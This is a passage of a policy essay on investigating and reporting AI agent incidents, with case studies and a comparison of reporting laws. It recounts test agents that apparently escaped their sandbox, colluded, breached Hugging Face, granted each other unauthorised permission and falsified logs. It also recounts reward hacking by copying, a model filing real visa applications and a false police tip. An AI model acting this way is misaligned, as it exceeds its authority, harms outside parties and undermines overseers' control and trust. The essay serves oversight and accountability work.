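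Kroll and colleagues would answer that this is one more reason not to rely on tests of a model. They also reject the focus on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They consider such scenarios speculative and think they draw attention away from the organisations that run today's systems. The complaint about attention is fair, but the rest of their argument doesn't support rejecting the focus on existential risk. A rushed company with weak controls is more dangerous if its product can do more damage. Safety researchers have long studied catastrophes that never happened, as Sagan did with nuclear weapons, and some AI agents have already got past their developers' controls.

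### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

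OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the shared messages and 700 joined the attack.

Much of the explanation would be familiar to an accident investigator. Staff had seen warnings but had not connected them. In late May one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert pointed to related activity, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a resulting outage in early July did not understand what the first team had seen. The Lion Air crew likewise took off without hearing what the previous crew had done to survive.

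OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives its customers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do, just as Uber had a reason for switching off Volvo's emergency brake. In later experiments, adding the standard instructions and surrounding software for customers cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This supports Kroll and colleagues, since the system around the model greatly changed how dangerous it was.

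OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate has the benefit of hindsight, as did Uber's simulation after Tempe.

OpenAI rewarded agents for completing tasks, but the reward was a poor proxy because an agent could sometimes earn it by cheating. For example, one agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high score. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. OpenAI says the rewards may have caused this behaviour in the test, but its evidence does not establish that they did.

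The agents also had no good way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages. Some agents already had the correct answers but carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which amounts to giving them a safe state.

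Its new alarm procedure would have helped Knight Capital. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they no longer have to understand a failure before stopping it. Thirty minutes is still a long time, given how much Knight lost in 45 minutes.

The agents worked against their restrictions and influenced one another, and neither cause has a real counterpart in the earlier cases. One agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent sent it permission, although neither had the authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, so agents with much the same training made opposite choices. A test of a single agent could easily have missed what hundreds did together.

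### Twenty visa applications

The Anthropic case was much less serious and is closer to the narrow failures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them.

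Knight had made a similar mistake in 2011, when it accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes. In both cases someone ran a test on a system that could reach the real world, and an ordinary barrier between the test and the real world would have prevented the harm. Knight's software sent the test data through a connection that people had built, but nobody at Anthropic had connected the practice form to the State Department. The model looked for a substitute, which is useful behavior in an agent when a web page is down and the substitute is harmless.

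Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the form case alongside other kinds of unintended action, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. It describes the real-world impact of these actions as minimal. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the twenty applications unless Anthropic also reports how often a practice page failed and the model simply stopped.

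In a separate review of hacking incidents during its own tests, Anthropic found two recurring faults in its model, Claude: it tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The misreading resembles Uber's software mislabeling a pedestrian, except that Claude's mistakes tended to let it carry on with the task, while Uber's errors did not consistently favor one outcome.

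### Working out why an agent acted

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan proposed a method for such cases in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They borrow from system safety and divide the possible causes into three kinds:

- system factors, such as the training data
- contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page the agent reads
- cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding what the user asked for

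To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documents about how the developer built it, access to the system, and details of its tools. News reports contain almost none of this, so the three researchers recommend that companies keep the records and hand them over on request.

The visa applications show how the method could work. The investigator would first find the moment in the log when the practice form failed. For the cognitive part, the model's written reasoning might show whether it mistook the real site for the practice one, or knew the difference and went ahead. The instructions and tools would show whether anyone had told the model what to do if the form was missing, and why it could reach the State Department. The training records might show that the model had earned rewards for finishing tasks by any available means. All three explanations could be true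 at once, and each suggests a different repair.

Investigators can also run the same agent again with one thing changed, which is impossible after a plane crash. Britain's AI Security Institute did this after the malicious code incident. It told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked just as often. If the model believed this, mistaking the target for a fake one was not the main cause. But it may have taken the statement as part of another test. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because the reason it gives is not always what produced its behaviour.

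METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR would ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Investigators of narrow systems, such as Knight's router, rarely needed to ask about motives.

### What companies have to report

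The sector rules for cars, aircraft, trading and medical devices apply to an AI agent only if someone uses it in one of those sectors, so lawmakers have written separate rules for AI. Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions, and the federal practices have since added another definition.

| Rules | What counts | Near misses | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | no | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
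| California's SB 53 | death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | only the deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | same as California | same as California | 72 hours |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls | yes | voluntary |

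The EU deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them, until December 2027 for most uses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

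GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach. In California, an official from the governor's emergency office told lawmakers that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. This is largely because nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

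The rule on deception is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, outside researchers found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes safety evaluations. But the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The state could perhaps have argued that the exclusion did not apply, though it would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

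The gap in the law was partly deliberate. The San Francisco Public Press reported that California's lawmakers weakened a provision on reporting hacking so that it applied only when someone was physically harmed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The emergency office says the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI has since called for strengthening the law.

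The federal practices define an incident by loss of control rather than harm. NIST, NSA and CISA count an incident even if nobody outside the company is affected, and they define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. They exclude cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, reasoning that someone did instruct it. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, and the visa applications probably do if 20 false filings count as "significant". The practices are voluntary, but Hoefer reports that a White House task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that in October an official was designing a process for doing so.

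Reporting deadlines are also less strict than they seem, because they usually run from the day a company discovers an incident. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned of the error in early October. A company could meet a 15-day deadline here even though the police had held a false tip for over two months. A reporting rule therefore works only if companies are also required to check for incidents.

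### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, published its proposals in September 2026. Each one addresses a weakness that the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents had exposed:

| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet weeks before the breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | the breach and the visa applications both happened during tests |
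| Require independent investigations of serious cases | outside researchers examined the breach only on terms OpenAI accepted |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Specify what data developers must keep | agents falsified some of their logs |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | state attorneys general began to investigate OpenAI |
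| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI made repairs and restarted its tests, and agents soon reached the internet again |

Independent investigation is probably the most valuable of these. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. It covers events from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out what OpenAI's staff had seen in May. Mission Local reports that the three researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They could study the agents in detail but not the organisation, and accident boards have found that many of the causes of accidents are organisational. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms with METR for its own hacking incidents, with at least eight weeks of access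 and permission for staff to share confidential information.

Near-miss reports could overwhelm the people who have to read them. If agents run ten million tasks a day and one in 10,000 produces a near miss, that makes 1,000 reports a day, most of them trivial. American car regulators had the same problem with minor collisions and raised their reporting threshold in 2025. A severity scale would help, with individual reports for the worst cases and monthly totals for the rest. Including the number of tasks would let readers calculate a rate. The federal agencies list severity scores as future work.

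### Candid reports and legal liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor wants the same information. OpenAI concedes in its published account that early signals should have triggered an earlier response, an admission that helps other developers but would also help anyone suing OpenAI. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week the account came out, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general is also investigating. Given these risks, a company lawyer may well advise the next developer to publish less.

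GovAI's proposed safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, follows the same reasoning as the waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot usually gains nothing from a mistake, while a company may have saved months by skipping a safeguard. If an early report cancelled a company's liability, it could skip safeguards and rely on reporting for protection. Hugging Face, which did nothing wrong, would then have to bear its own losses.

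A narrower protection seems better. The law could keep what staff tell an independent investigator out of civil suits, but leave the logs and other original records available to the victims' lawyers. Engineers could then speak freely about why they let a test continue, and Hugging Face could still use the logs to prove what the agents did. The protection should not cover companies that conceal an incident or destroy records. It should also require adequate monitoring, because otherwise companies would be safest if they didn't monitor their systems.
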